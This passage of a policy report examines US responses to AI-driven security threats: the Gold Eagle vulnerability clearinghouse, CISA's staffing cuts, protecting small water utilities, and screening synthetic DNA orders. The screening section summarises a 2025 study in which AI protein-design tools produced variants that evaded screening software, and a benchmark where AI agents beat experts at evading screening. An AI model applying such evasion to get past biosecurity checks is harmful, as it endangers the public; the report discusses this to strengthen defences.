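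Under separate instructions, CISA also had 30 days to issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, expand programmes that offer AI-based defensive tools, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) quoted CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, promising federal agencies access to an AI platform within days. CISA has since directed those agencies to prioritise updates by risk, but its directives generally do not bind private companies.

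The order also asks agencies to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most capable new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Developers and officials would choose those partners together, and the partners could start repairing their own systems before the public, including attackers, had access to those models.

Agencies must carry out the order with money Congress has already appropriated. The White House budget office had 30 days to check whether existing grant programmes had money available for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". Like the matching credits that Kertai and Castro propose, such grants could lengthen the queue for repair. If they raised monthly finds in the example from 1,000 to 1,200 while repairs stayed the same, the backlog after a year would be 7,200 instead of 4,800.

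### What Gold Eagle does

The Treasury missed its deadline by less than two weeks. The White House (2026) announced on 14 July that Gold Eagle was already receiving and prioritising reports, and promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Gold Eagle would use existing federal authorities and resources, so it launched without a separate budget.

Reports arrive through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an online platform that anyone may use. It is run by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded team with decades of experience handling such reports. Gold Eagle's software uses automation and AI to check incoming reports, merge duplicates and suggest priorities. A report that meets the standards for private disclosure then becomes a case in VINCE, and the centre's analysts can raise it with the makers of the affected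 software.

Officials described a larger effort at the launch, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Engineers from government and industry would work together on the fixes, and the government would search for flaws itself using models including Anthropic's Mythos. Officials were still building a way to share details of unpatched flaws without leaking them.

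CISA described Gold Eagle more modestly a month later. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reported that the agency presented it as a tool for the initial sorting of reports, which would supplement private efforts and leave VINCE as the main disclosure system. An unfunded programme could more plausibly produce a sorting tool than a national repair service, though such a tool speeds up only the second of the six steps.

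The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA take part alongside the Treasury, as do open-source groups and infrastructure companies that the White House did not name. Anthropic has said it will join. The launch statement gave no count of flaws received or repaired, and in mid-August Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much the programme would achieve.

In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, urged the government to record three measures before the programme could affect them: repair rates, time to patch and how often the same bugs return. Without this baseline, nobody will be able to tell whether the programme helped.

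### Duplication, staffing and secrecy

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the software security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government did not need to step in because companies were already doing the job. Three private schemes had started within about a month of the launch. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Athena from the security firm Chainguard organises findings, and IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell. Gold Eagle overlaps with all of them. It can stop its own participants from scanning the same code twice, but it has no influence over the many researchers who never join. Moussouris thinks it could more realistically stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

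Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, also doubted that organisations still need much help telling real flaws from false ones. Anthropic's results support him, since the outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed. But many of the CVE Program's participants reported polished, plausible submissions that turned out to be wrong. Both are probably right about the reports they see. A company with a leading model and a careful set-up sends good reports, but volunteer maintainers receive chatbot-generated reports from anyone, so a public filter would help them most.

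Analysts still have to review the reports that pass through that filter, and Moussouris said that the CERT Coordination Center has too few of them for a programme of this size. Without more money, she warned, reports could wait weeks or months for review. Merging duplicates before an analyst sees them saves some of that time, but a government that wanted Gold Eagle to work at scale would have to pay for more staff.

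Collecting unpatched flaws in one place also creates a target. Moussouris asked why a hacker would attack a thousand software projects separately when one break-in could yield all their secrets. The danger grows with the backlog, because a thief could use any flaw still waiting for repair. Gold Eagle could limit the damage by accepting only flaws that need national coordination. Lorenc expects this to happen anyway, with most finders still reporting flaws first to whoever maintains the software.

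Companies have their own reasons not to report flaws. A lawyer cited in Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, said a bank that reports a flaw could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security official, raised a similar worry, especially about flaws that have no fix yet.

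A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, and a White House official said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. In February Congress extended the law only to the end of September, although the administration wanted ten years. Such a short extension gives little assurance to a company deciding whether to reveal its own weaknesses. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Wiley, suggests that a contract for participants might fill some of the gap.

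### Can a central office set priorities?

The critics were more positive about Gold Eagle's possible role in deciding what to fix first. The government knows things that volunteer maintainers do not, such as which industries a criminal gang is attacking now and which systems a foreign state wants to sabotage. It can use that knowledge to tell developers which patches to write first, and then tell operators which to install or how to protect an industrial machine that nobody can patch. Lorenc called such advice "a really important role for the government". Small utilities and local governments would benefit most, because they cannot gather this information themselves.

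Moussouris objects that no single order of repair suits everyone. She says two or three of the four criteria that CISA gives federal agencies for ranking updates depend on the organisation. A flaw in a payment system matters more to a bank than to a hospital, and the hospital may be unable to restart a machine that a patient is using.

This limits a central ranking but does not make it useless. Whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw does not vary between organisations, and it is the fact that a small organisation is least able to discover. Gold Eagle could supply that fact and leave each organisation to judge its own exposure. Since this autumn's attackers have mostly used known weaknesses, the advice would have to cover old flaws that already have patches as well as the new ones that AI is finding.

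### Which agency should lead

CISA used to be central to identifying exploitable flaws and warning about them. Its position was already weak by April 2026, when Axios' *Scoop* reported that the agency lacked access to Mythos Preview. The NSA was using the model, and the Commerce Department was reportedly testing it. The Treasury and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were negotiating wider access for civilian agencies.

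In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) described a draft of the order that put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse and gave CISA a supporting role. CISA had already lost many staff, and Michael Daniel, a cyber coordinator under President Obama, said it no longer had "the bench strength" to advise the White House properly.

The Treasury's lead makes some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Cairncross, at the White House, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

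Moussouris's objection is more practical. Researchers report unpatched flaws to people they trust, and they have long worked with CISA and the CERT Coordination Center. The Treasury has no such relationships, and coordinating software repairs is not part of its mission. Stamos would drop the new structure and restore CISA's staff and partnerships. His proposal assumes that CISA was effective before the cuts, which some experts doubted even then, according to Axios.

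The Treasury is in charge of the clearinghouse, while reports go through CISA's established disclosure system. This preserves some of the trust Moussouris describes, but it leaves CISA doing much of the work without control over its priorities.

CISA's standing fell further in the autumn. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in it. Later that month DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving for a new job. Departures like hers make Stamos's plan harder to carry out, because rebuilding the working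 relationships would take years even if a later government returned the legal role to CISA in a day.

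## Protecting water utilities, hospitals and local governments

A warning from Gold Eagle helps only if the recipient has time to act on it. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and more than 90% of them serve fewer than 10,000 people, according to the trade outlet Channel Dive. One utility that recently met with security volunteers had two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade.

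Water utilities and local governments are already targets. In April 2026 CISA warned that hackers who support Iran's government had broken into the systems of municipalities, water utilities and energy companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Last Mile Cybersecurity*. In late July intruders hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and about a dozen states then reported similar activity. Officials suspected Iran but had not confirmed its involvement, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026). State officials said in Route Fifty's *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas* (2026) that the affected systems kept running safely.

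### Why the weakest defenders gain least

New AI tools for defence mostly help organisations that already have security staff. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call the rest "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, leave security jobs unfilled and install patches late. An AI tool that reviews new code does little for a utility that doesn't write software. A tool that lists every device on a network or monitors traffic for intruders would help more, but someone has to adapt it to each network and pay to keep it running.

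In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Hinchman (2026) testified for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that water utilities have connected pumps and valves to the internet so that staff can operate them remotely. Much of the equipment predates the threat of cyberattacks and often cannot work with modern security software. Replacing it takes money that utilities also need to meet clean-water rules.

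Murphy and Stone explain why most of these organisations escaped attack for so long despite weak security. Most steps of a break-in used to need a skilled person, few people had the skills, and the police could sometimes trace those who did through their habits and reused code. Weak targets far outnumbered capable attackers, and a year without an attack gave nobody a reason to raise the security budget. AI weakens all three limits on attackers because it does more of the work, coaches beginners and leaves fewer personal traces. The NCSC's account of this autumn's fast, cheap attack programs is close to what Murphy and Stone predicted in August 2025.

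The suspected Iranian campaign fits their theory less well. A state that wants to frighten people does not need a ransom, so it may attack a village utility that criminals would ignore, even if AI has not made the attack cheaper.

Lack of money is also only part of the problem. A grant would not have fixed the failures behind the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits. Its auditors had told it to automate its patching and keep a proper list of its machines, but it had done neither by March 2017, when the US government warned it of a flaw in software it used. Staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took the records of about 148 million Americans, and Equifax took 76 days to notice.

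### When underspending makes sense

Murphy and Stone do not estimate these costs, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a breach would cost a small utility $200,000 in repairs and overtime, and its customers another $800,000 in closed businesses, bottled water and illness. Monitoring and a part-time technician would cost $40,000 a year and halve the chance of a breach.

| Yearly chance of a breach without protection | Utility saves per year | Utility and customers save per year | Is $40,000 worth spending? |
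|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4,000 | $20,000 | No |
| 8% | $8,000 | $40,000 | Breaks even for everyone together |
| 20% | $20,000 | $100,000 | Yes for everyone together, no for the utility |
| 40% | $40,000 | $200,000 | Breaks even for the utility alone |

At a 4% chance of a successful attack, the utility is right not to buy protection, even counting its customers' losses. If AI makes successful attacks five times as common, the chance rises to 20%. Protection is then worth two and a half times its cost for everyone together, but only half its cost for the utility alone, so the utility still declines. Public money can change the outcome when the chance is between 8% and 40%, and at 20% a subsidy of a little over $20,000 would be enough.

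This supports Murphy and Stone's conclusion, with two reservations. Many water utilities belong to the towns they serve, so a town council ought to count its residents' losses as its own. It may not, because residents notice a higher monthly water bill but not failed attacks. The answer also depends heavily on how well the protection works. If it stopped one breach in five instead of one in two, the $40,000 would only just break even at a 20% chance.

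Murphy and Stone want governments to let people sue organisations that lose their data through poor security, and to subsidise audits for organisations without security experts. Lawsuits are appropriate for a company like Equifax, but a town utility would raise its bills to cover the damages, so the customers whose data it lost would pay them. Murphy and Stone themselves doubt that the threat of a lawsuit would make small organisations improve their security.

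### Scanning, shared warnings and paid monitoring

Scanning is the cheapest service to offer. CISA checks a utility's internet-facing machines from outside and reports the known flaws it finds. To join, a utility sends an email, fills in a form and waits ten days, according to the guide *Free Tools to Assist with Cybersecurity*. Attackers mostly use known flaws, so these are the right ones to look for, but the utility still has to fix them. Tisdale, a witness before the House science committee, compared such information to a fire alarm and said that the government also has to send the fire engine. There is still no comparison of break-ins at scanned utilities with those at similar utilities that never signed up.

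Sharing warnings of attacks among utilities has a similar weakness, because only 1% of community water systems belong to WaterISAC, the industry's centre for such alerts. *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, blames the membership fees. A bill to subsidise them is stuck in a House subcommittee. But price may not be the whole explanation, since WaterISAC has also agreed to give free services to utilities that serve 3,300 people or fewer and belong to their state's rural water association.

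DEF CON Franklin, a project named after the DEF CON hacker conference and run with the University of Chicago, began by placing 27 volunteers with 21 utilities in seven states from late 2024. The volunteers changed default passwords, added a second login step, mapped networks and wrote plans for responding to an attack, which almost none of the utilities already had. The only evidence that this helped is praise from participants quoted in Cybersecurity Dive. By this summer the project was working with only six of the utilities. Some had dropped out to deal with more pressing matters such as lead pipes.

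The volunteers also learned that utilities turn down free products because of the added costs. Jake Braun, the project's founder, called most of these offers "free like a puppy". A utility might have to buy an expensive device to use the free licence, or hire a consultant to read the data.

On 7 August 2026 Franklin and the National Rural Water Association launched the Water Watch Center, which tries to avoid that problem by paying for the whole service. Five security firms supply monitoring for utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people, and Franklin's volunteers connect the utilities to it. When the software detects an attack or a weakness, the firm alerts the utility and explains the problem. The utility then fixes it or asks for a volunteer. The firms also send what they learn to the centre, which plans to remove the utilities' names and pass the information to WaterISAC.

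Philanthropists pay for all this, beginning with Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist. Braun told Channel Dive that he has enough money for current operations but wants to add tens of thousands of utilities, and that the federal government will eventually have to pay. By late November more than 100 utilities in 26 states had joined or expressed interest, according to MATR's *Free Cybersecurity Support Now Available for Rural Water Utilities* (2026). Even if all had joined, they would be roughly one in 450 of those eligible.

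It is too early to know whether the monitoring prevents harm. The five firms work in slightly different ways, and Braun wants to test them all to find the best model. The tests could produce the evidence Congress needs, provided the centre counts successful break-ins as well as alerts.

The federal government is trying something similar. Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that began in Texas on 31 August, connects utilities with free services from federal agencies, the state and private companies. The White House had been preparing it for months before the July attacks, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). Texas is an easy place to start, because it created its own cyber command last year with $135 million of state money. Success there would be weak evidence that the program would work in a state without similar resources.

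### Grants, visiting experts and new equipment

Grants let local governments buy software, training or a shared technician that they lack. The 2021 infrastructure law created the main federal scheme, the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, and provided $1 billion over four years. The programme lapsed on 30 September 2025. According to *Water Utilities*, by the law firm Nossaman, Congress temporarily revived it that November, along with the 2015 information-sharing law. A temporary revival extends a programme's legal authority without adding money, and a county would struggle to hire a technician on a grant that may end within months. The scheme also excludes privately owned hospitals, because the money goes to governments.

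The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a training pilot that offers evidence on what such money should buy. The institute offered utilities a free course on passwords, software updates, suspicious emails and file storage, with a personal coach. Staff phoned more than 1,000 utilities, but only a handful of those started the course. Recruitment through trade associations worked better. In all, 72 utilities started the course and 43 finished. Respondents to a follow-up survey most often named a lack of security staff and a lack of funding as reasons they might not act on what they had learned.

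More than 90% of them also said they understood the basics better. Self-reported understanding is a weak measure of safety, and none of the surveyed utilities reported a ransomware attack during the pilot, so the course's effect during a real attack is unknown. New York improved attendance cheaply by counting the course towards the training hours that wastewater operators already need to keep their licences.

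Personal visits look more promising. The US Department of Agriculture pays travelling technicians, called circuit riders, to help rural utilities with their operations. In a year-long trial that ended in 2025, it extended the service to cybersecurity, with 24 full assessments and nearly 300 contacts. FDD reports that utilities were most willing to take part when someone came in person and spoke plainly. Both the House and Senate versions of the Farm Bill now include dedicated cyber teams. The trial did not measure break-ins either, but it addressed the obstacle that made the telephone campaign fail. The technicians' employers also already know the utilities.

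Replacing equipment fixes the most fundamental weaknesses but costs the most. A modern pump controller can require a proper login and accept updates, which removes weaknesses that training cannot fix. The case for replacement rests on engineering, since nobody has published a cost per prevented breach. The Idaho National Laboratory is expanding a test site to resemble a real city water system, and a government could use it to compare controllers before buying thousands. Disconnecting the old controllers from the internet is cheaper, but staff then lose remote access and have to drive to each pumping station.

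### Running by hand and restoring from backups

The best evidence from real attacks is about how utilities keep running after an intruder gets in. Ransomware, which locks up an organisation's data until it pays, has disrupted water utilities in California, New Jersey and Nevada, and their staff ran systems by hand for a time. When a group linked to Iran hacked a Pennsylvania utility in November 2023, workers stopped pumping at one station, then kept the water flowing by operating the system manually, which they still knew how to do.

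These cases show that manual operation can work, but not how often it does. National rules on reporting such attacks are still unfinished, as Hinchman points out, so nobody has a full count. A two-person utility may manage one station by hand but not ten, and fewer people know how as older operators retire. Public money could pay for written procedures, spare parts, regular drills and agreements to borrow staff from neighbours, although neighbours can help less when a campaign hits 30 utilities at once.

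Hospitals find it harder to switch to manual work, because staff need records, test results and scans at the bedside. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day, even though Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

Backups let an organisation rebuild without paying a ransom. They must be stored where an intruder cannot reach them, and a utility's backups should include the settings of its pumps and treatment equipment as well as its billing records. Staff also need to have practised restoring them, since an untested backup may be incomplete. Backups do not protect against data theft, so they would not have helped the people whose details leaked in Japan. It is unknown how many small utilities have tried a full restoration, but Franklin's experience with missing plans suggests that few have.

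Recovery measures may be cheap enough to change the earlier calculation. Suppose that drills and separate backups cost the utility $10,000 a year and halve the damage from a breach. With a 20% chance of a breach, the utility alone saves $20,000 a year, so it should buy them even without a subsidy. Monitoring would then save everyone together $50,000 instead of $100,000, which is not much more than its $40,000 cost. These prices are again invented, but a government with a limited budget has good reason to pay for recovery first and then see how much risk remains.

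### A smaller CISA

CISA, which supplies much of the free federal help, has lost about a third of its staff since early 2025. Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral who works at FDD, told a House subcommittee in April that 40% of posts in key mission areas were vacant, by the agency's own assessment. He also cited press reports that the division that works with infrastructure operators had lost as much as 95% of its staff.

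For fiscal year 2027 the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by a further $707 million, to just over $2 billion. Members of both parties had been prepared to give the agency about $2.6 billion before a dispute over immigration enforcement held up its parent department's budget, according to The Cipher Brief's *America's Cyber Strategy Has a Budget Problem* (2026). The cuts would fall heavily on CISA's help for outside organisations. According to Hinchman's figures, the administration requested about 58% of the 2026 level for infrastructure assessments and related work, and about 35% for work with operators and other partners.

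In a report of 5 June, the House Appropriations Committee trimmed CISA's budget but told the agency to sustain or expand nearly every mission, according to FDD's *5 Reasons Why CISA Is Indispensable to America’s Cyber Defense* (2026). The report was only one step towards a final budget, and the committee left CISA to work out how to do the same work with fewer people.

The administration says it is returning CISA to its "core mission" and closing offices it does not need. A reasonable argument for this is that only CISA can order civilian federal agencies to repair their systems, whereas states, trade associations and companies can help a water utility, as they are doing in Texas. CISA has also been slow to show that its outreach works. In 2021 the GAO told it to assess its support for the communications industry, and Montgomery, who opposes the cuts, says CISA still has not done so.

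Critics reply that local organisations cannot replace what CISA is giving up. Several of the most detailed criticisms come from FDD, which also helped to run the training pilot, so they are not independent of one another. But the critics have the better case on small utilities. The Water Watch Center is the most ambitious private replacement so far, and its founder says it cannot reach most of the country without federal money. The lack of data on CISA's outreach is a reason to measure that work before ending it.

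On 25 November the White House announced a new programme whose aims include modernising federal systems (*President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). Arcand’s article for the conservative outlet Townhall, *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026), also mentions new hires. Better federal systems protect the agencies that use them, but a rural utility would gain more if some of the new staff replaced the people who used to answer its calls.

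### Britain's reliance on standards

Britain relies more on telling organisations how to secure their systems. Its Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, certifies those that meet five basic requirements, including installing fixes for serious flaws within 14 days. Certification is voluntary for most organisations, and basic security measures are still far from universal. In a 2025 government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

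For water, Britain goes further and legally requires large suppliers to manage their cyber risks. This is practical because big regional companies supply most of the country and can employ specialists. American law requires risk assessments only from drinking-water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people, and the Environmental Protection Agency has told the GAO that its powers to require more are limited. The US industry's proposal for binding standards would mainly cover utilities above the same size. About 90% of American water utilities are smaller than that, and a legal duty would not give a two-person utility more staff to carry it out.

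## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists order synthetic DNA by sending a supplier a sequence, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's chemical units (nucleotides), and the supplier sends back the physical molecule. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, before shipping. Suppliers already employ specialists, which makes a legal duty to screen easier for them to meet.

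A gene designed by an AI model is only text until somebody turns it into a molecule that a living cell can copy, which is why Chan and colleagues regard DNA synthesis as a natural place for a safeguard. Concern about DNA synthesis predates such models. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis.

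Screening covers only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering DNA made from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Screening also would not stop someone who stole a live sample from a laboratory.

### How a supplier checks an order

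Software first compares the ordered sequence with a database of known ones. According to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the American rule treats a stretch of DNA as a "sequence of concern" if its closest match belongs to a pathogen or toxin that the government regulates. The rule exempts any stretch that also occurs, letter for letter, in an unregulated organism, because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. The comparison also covers the proteins that the DNA encodes.

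The supplier then checks that the customer is a real person with a legitimate use for the material. A match does not prove bad intent, since vaccine researchers need such sequences. Staff therefore review doubtful orders and may ask the customer what the DNA is for. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the supplier can refuse the order and report it to the authorities.

Each supplier sees only its own orders, which limits screening. Chan and colleagues suggest that suppliers share information, which could expose suspicious patterns that no single supplier would notice. Customers may object because a sequence can be a trade secret. The SecureDNA system partly addresses this concern by comparing an order with a database of hazards without revealing either one to the other side.

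### The 2025 test with AI-designed proteins

In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues tested whether AI could defeat screening that looks for similarity to known hazards. They used protein-design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening systems, which did not detect the variants reliably.

The researchers told the software makers about their findings before publishing, and the makers updated their products. On average, the updated systems caught about 97% of the variants that computer models rated most likely to keep their harmful function. The exercise took place entirely on computers, so it did not establish how many variants would have worked. Chan and colleagues stress that an unfamiliar sequence is not necessarily dangerous.

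This was much like patching a software vulnerability, and more patches will be needed. Wittmann's team expected advances in AI design to require stronger tools soon. Chan and colleagues describe a later benchmark in which every AI agent tested beat the median human expert on a set of tasks that included evading screening. They want screening to consider what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. This is harder because software must predict a protein's function instead of looking up similar sequences.

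Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that promotes screening, has become more cautious about it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, which sets out the organisation's plans, Monrad and colleagues (2026) write that many current screening procedures may be inadequate without further updates, and that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough. They remain optimistic about the fixes but would move their effort elsewhere if screening proved less robust than they had hoped.

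### From a voluntary code to a condition of funding

The industry began to regulate itself before governments did. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure for checking sequences and customers, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Non-binding federal guidance followed in 2010.

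President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a firmer measure, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued on 29 April 2024. As a condition of federal funding for life-science research, laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screened orders. The laboratories' purchasing departments would enforce the rule, so the government would not have to license suppliers.

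On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Rutgers University's guide for its researchers, *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids*, quotes the aim as a "commonsense approach" that would still be comprehensive and verifiable. No new version had appeared by the August 2025 deadline, or a year after it. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, relaying a *Washington Post* investigation, reported that the White House had cut its biosecurity team when Trump returned to office. An official replied that the administration was strengthening a Biden-era policy it considered too limited.

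During the wait, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Their support is helpful, but the requirement would put little burden on their own companies because the duty would fall on another industry.

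The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It keeps the link to federal funding, but a supplier's own statement that it screens orders is no longer enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, will write the standards and test the screening systems. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, with the last in October 2027.

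| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier screens | The supplier's own public statement | A screening system verified by NIST, and a place on the federal list |
| Shortest order covered | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Machines that print DNA in the laboratory | Makers should build in screening | The machine must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |

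Violators of the U.S. DNA screening policy can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university. That gives universities a strong reason to control purchases centrally, though Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects it to create a lot of work for their biosafety officers.

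### What public money can buy

Suppliers pay for daily screening, but they have less reason to pay for resources they all share. One is an agreed list of sequences of concern, which NIST will now maintain along with the method for applying it. Another is a common set of test sequences. Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* describes a set that lets researchers compare several screening tools on the same dangerous and harmless examples. Without a common test, a supplier cannot easily tell whether a cheaper tool performs worse.

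Governments can also pay for audits. Under the new policy, NIST will red-team suppliers as well as their software. Testing the suppliers matters because even good software won't stop a dangerous order if the employee who reads its warnings approves everything.

The weak point is NIST's budget. The agency's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that it must do a lot of work in a short time without knowing whether the money will come. If NIST falls behind, suppliers cannot get their systems verified and laboratories cannot comply. A modest appropriation for the testing would probably do more good than a large subsidy for suppliers.

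### The unscreened fifth of the market

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both public and private customers may screen everybody, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

This gap matters because a determined buyer can look for a supplier that does not screen. Suppose that suppliers that screen orders take 80% of all orders and stop 90% of the dangerous ones they receive. A buyer who places a dangerous order with a supplier chosen at random, in proportion to its share of orders, has a 72% chance of being stopped (0.8 × 0.9). That chance falls to zero if the buyer finds and uses a supplier that does not screen.

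| Share of orders screened | Chance of stopping a buyer who picks at random | Chance of stopping a buyer who finds an unscreened supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0% |
| 80% | 72% | 0% |
| 95% | 86% | 0% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% (no unscreened supplier remains) |

Against a buyer who can identify a supplier that doesn't screen orders, nearly all the benefit comes from getting the last suppliers to screen. Real buyers fall between the two columns. If half of them could identify such a supplier, 80% coverage would stop 36% of all buyers.

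Reporting flagged orders also matters because it can stop a buyer from trying again. In the example, a buyer who picks at random and can retry after each refusal has about an 81% chance of success within five attempts. If the police visit after the first refusal, the chance stays at 28%. The new policy requires the screening systems themselves to report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. These reports may prove as valuable as the refusals.

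Monrad and colleagues aim to have more than 80% of suppliers screening by 2030. They also want it to be hard for an attacker to tell which suppliers might let an order through, which would address part of the problem. The federal list of approved suppliers makes this harder, because laboratories need the list to obey the rule, but anybody can see which companies are missing from it. The list is an imperfect guide, since a missing company may still screen. The conflict would disappear if every supplier had to qualify.

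That would take an act of Congress. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were still pending on 12 November, when NTI urged their sponsors to merge them. NTI wants the Commerce Department to write binding rules within a year of enactment, covering every supplier, reseller and maker of DNA-printing machines, whoever the customer is. Its target is early in the next Congress, which opens in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Until a law passes, a later president can revise the November policy without anyone's approval.

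### Britain, the European Union and buyers who go abroad

Britain issued voluntary guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed legal duties for suppliers as part of a wider Biotech Act. The American policy reaches only companies that want federally funded customers, whereas the European proposal, if adopted, would also cover orders from private buyers.

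Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories. Companies worry about the opposite effect, that strict rules in one country will send customers to suppliers in another. Hopkins's argument is plausible for large exporters, but a small foreign company that sells only locally would have no such incentive to screen, and an attacker needs only one such company.

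### Cost and false alarms

Screening costs money, and a company that skips it can charge less. The new policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible suppliers have had to compete with such companies. This helps explain why major American suppliers support a law that would bind the whole market. Hopkins says their support is one reason for the issue's political momentum, but also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. For instance, established companies could favour paperwork that a new competitor cannot afford. Free software reduces that danger, and Tessa Alexanian, who now runs Sentinel Bio's screening programme, previously built an open-source tool.

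False alarms are probably the larger expense, because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and the software flags nine of those ten along with 1% of the harmless orders. Staff then have about 10,000 false alarms to review, or roughly 1,100 for every dangerous order flagged. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time jobs across the industry.

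These numbers are invented, but if they are roughly right, the cost is bearable unless false alarms are far more common than 1%. Lowering the threshold from 200 nucleotides to 50 tends to produce more doubtful matches, because a short stretch of DNA is more likely than a long one to occur in harmless organisms. Chan and colleagues add that matches become less informative as databases fill up with relatives of known pathogens. A reviewer who has seen a thousand harmless alarms may also get bored and approve the next order without checking it properly. Auditors could measure how often this happens by placing test orders among the real ones.

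Esvelt, by contrast, worries that the threshold is still too high, because the rule doesn't cover orders shorter than 50 nucleotides. Lowering it again would add to the reviewers' work, and better software and information sharing between suppliers might achieve more.

### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA itself, so no outside supplier sees the sequence or checks the user. The November policy therefore puts the check inside the machine. This will work only if users cannot tamper with the device and it keeps receiving updates like those that followed the 2025 test.

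The rule applies to new machines. Gronvall notes in 王's article that many older ones are already in use, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. A government could pay laboratories to hand in machines that cannot screen, but nobody has published a price for such a scheme. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, no one works full-time on securing these devices.

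## Detecting an outbreak early: from BioWatch to sequencing everything

If an attacker gets around DNA screening, the first sign might be patients with what looks like flu, and doctors could take days or weeks to realise it is something worse. An earlier warning would give health officials time to hand out drugs, develop a test or ask people to stay at home.

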